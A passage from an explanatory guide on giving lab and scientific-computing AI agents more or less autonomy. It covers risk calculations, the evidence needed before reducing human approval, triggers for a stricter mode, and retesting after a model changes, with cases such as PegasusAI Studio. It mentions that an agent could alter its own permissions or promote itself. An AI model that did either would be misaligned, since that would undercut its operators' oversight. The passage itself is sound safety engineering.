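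The calculation works even less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose each action also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion, and the operator puts the cost of an explosion at $10 million. That risk takes $10 off the value of each action, so approval is no longer worthwhile. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the risk takes off $100. By the 3/*n* rule, the operator would need about three million failure-free runs to show that the chance is below one in a million, so in practice the result depends on the operator's guess.

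Putting a dollar value on an injury also lets many small gains outweigh it, even if the gains go to people other than the one injured. For deaths, serious injuries and damage that would permanently close the laboratory, it makes more sense to set a fixed condition first. Under that condition, the agent can't take an action that could cause such an outcome, in any mode, until independent protection makes the outcome acceptably unlikely. The operator can then use averages to compare the remaining modes.

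Uncertainty about *p* matters for ordinary losses too. In the third row of the table, full execution is the best mode only if fewer than about 0.41% of commands are harmful. An agent with 300 failure-free runs could still have a harmful-command rate of 1%. At that rate, approval would be worth more than full execution, about $28 versus $20. It takes about 725 failure-free runs to bring the upper bound on *p* down to 0.41%.

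The quantities also affect one another. For example, a better agent lowers *p* but may also lower *d*, because reviewers miss a larger share of harmful commands when they are rare. The most damaging mistakes may be the hardest for reviewers to see. It is therefore worth repeating the calculation with pessimistic values and choosing a mode that still does reasonably well.

### Why PegasusAI Studio has nothing on autopilot

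An operator *promotes* an action by moving it to a mode that requires less human approval, and *demotes* it by moving it back. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) gives a careful account of a decision not to promote. PegasusAI Studio is a web application in which agents write, run and repair scientific computing workflows on shared clusters. It manages computing jobs, not physical equipment, so a bad action usually wastes processor time or damages files.

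The system has three modes. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", it can act, but some actions need confirmation. At "autopilot", it acts without asking. The default is "approve", and the developers have matched its confirmation requirements to the risk of each action. The agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project folders. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

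In one case, two runs of a workflow to reconstruct the Event Horizon Telescope's images of the black hole M87 had failed because some of the packaged software was missing. The agent found the cause, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the workflow. All 55 jobs then succeeded, less than an hour after the first failure.

Thareja and colleagues still did not move any class of action to autopilot. Their rule is that "autonomy must follow evidence", and they don't yet know how often the agent succeeds without human correction. They chose the case studies themselves, and most users so far have been the developers or people who already knew the underlying software.

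To collect the missing evidence, the system records every failed run, including whether the user asked the agent for help, whether they ran the workflow again and how that run ended. The user then reports whether the agent's suggestion fixed the problem. No user reports were available for evaluation when the paper appeared.

These records should show which repairs work, but only a failed run creates one, so a workflow that finishes normally with a wrong result leaves no record. In a laboratory, a wrong calibration can produce a full set of plausible data, so an operator would also need to check a sample of the runs that appeared to succeed.

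### Evidence for promotion

Microsoft publishes a simpler rule for an agent that diagnoses and repairs cloud services. It advises operators to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to autonomous mode for the kinds of action they consistently approve. Operators set the mode separately for each kind of incident, and a global ceiling, set to review by default, limits how much autonomy any of these settings can give the agent.

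Separate settings and a ceiling would also suit a laboratory, but the four-week waiting period is too weak a test for equipment. An incident that happens three times a week produces only 12 cases in that time, and 12 good recommendations are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence. Consistent approval may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading the recommendations.

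A reviewer's mistakes make an agent look safer than it is. In *n* commands, a reviewer can expect to reject about *n* × *p* × *d* harmful ones, so

*p* ≈ harmful commands rejected / (*n* × *d*).

Suppose a reviewer rejects two harmful commands in every 1,000 the agent proposes. The agent's error rate is about 0.3% if the reviewer catches 70% of harmful commands, but about 4% if the reviewer catches 5%. Operators therefore need planted test commands, which measure *d*, or a second expert who checks a sample of the approved commands without time pressure.

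A record with no observed failures needs the same correction. The figure of 725 failure-free runs in the invented example is correct only if someone would have noticed every harmful command. If the only check is a reviewer who catches 70% of them, the operator needs about 1,035 runs, which would take more than 20 weeks at 50 runs a week.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists further conditions an operator might set: a minimum observation period, evidence from several sources, tests under stress and in unfamiliar situations, no critical violations, and limits that widen in stages. The paper warns against combining everything into a single trust score, because good analysis is not evidence of safe execution. Its example is a trading agent that earns permission to trade small amounts of a few assets but still can't borrow money or transfer funds.

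For a heater agent, the first stage might allow temperatures from 20 to 40 °C on samples that are easy to replace. A later stage could extend the range to 60 °C. The initial restrictions limit the damage from a mistake while the operator is still learning how often mistakes happen. The trial also needs to cover a cold morning, a busy week and a new batch of samples, because 700 runs on one quiet weekend don't test those conditions.

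Promotion should also need a person's decision. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a framework that sets autonomy separately for each skill. Under it, an agent can't promote itself and needs both evidence of competence at that skill and a recorded human authorisation. The agent's written procedures should need a person's approval too. At the Advanced Photon Source, an agent worked out how to find the beam position monitors that had failed most often over two years. Staff packaged the method for repeated use only after a system expert had checked it.

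### Triggers for a stricter mode

Demotion can be faster than promotion because an unnecessary demotion usually just adds some review time, while a late one can lead to the loss of a detector. *The Digital Apprentice* makes demotion automatic when quality falls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests a cool-down period so that an action doesn't keep switching between modes.

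For equipment, sensible triggers include

- a harmful command, even if an interlock stopped it
- a disagreement between the agent's reading and an independent sensor
- repeated retries of the same failed step
- a sample or task outside the tested range
- missing logs, because nobody can then check the other triggers.

Operators should count interlock trips as well as accidents. A trip prevents damage, but it also shows that the agent sent a command it shouldn't have.

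When mistakes do little damage, an operator can allow for chance before changing the mode. If the true rate of harmful commands is 0.2%, the chance of two or more in 100 is less than 2%, so two is good evidence that the rate has risen. For an action that could injure someone, one harmful command is enough reason to change the mode.

Approval mode is not always the right fallback. If reviewers catch too few of the harmful commands planted to test them, the operator should return the action to analysis-only mode until the reviews or the technical limits have been improved. If the mode changes when nobody is available to approve commands, such as at 3 a.m., the equipment has to go to the safe state chosen for unanswered approval requests, without help from the agent.

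Someone may also have to fix the problem before work can resume. Wu and colleagues tested their remote control on an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. People tended to finish faster with separate controls for moving and tilting the gripper. The study had few participants, so this result is preliminary, but it shows that operators can test and practise their recovery skills before they need them.

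### After a model or equipment change

Evidence gathered with one model may not apply to its replacement. *Soei* (2026), which proposes five autonomy levels for coding agents, addresses this by replaying a fixed set of tests. If a model upgrade pushes a result past its threshold, the agent automatically loses the level it had earned. A laboratory could run such tests in a sandbox, then require human approval for a period while the new version runs the real machine.

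Not every change requires starting again from nothing:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | The full sandbox tests, then a trial with approval for every promoted action |
| New tool or script | Every action that uses it |
| Replaced sensor or motor | Calibration, limits and interlocks, then a short trial with approval |
| New type of sample | The limits, with someone who knows the sample |

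Some changes happen automatically. Du and colleagues describe systems that switch to a local backup model when the main one is unreachable, and recommend showing the user the switch or requiring approval for it. An agent given more autonomy while running one model shouldn't keep its permissions when another model takes over, unless the operator has tested both.

Memory can also change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. Du and colleagues want new memories and procedures to take effect only after evaluation, expert review and approval, with version numbers and a way to restore earlier versions. They also say an agent's record of a past approval must not count as authorisation for a later action. If a supplier has withdrawn the earlier model, the operator can restore the old instructions and tools but not the agent that passed the tests.
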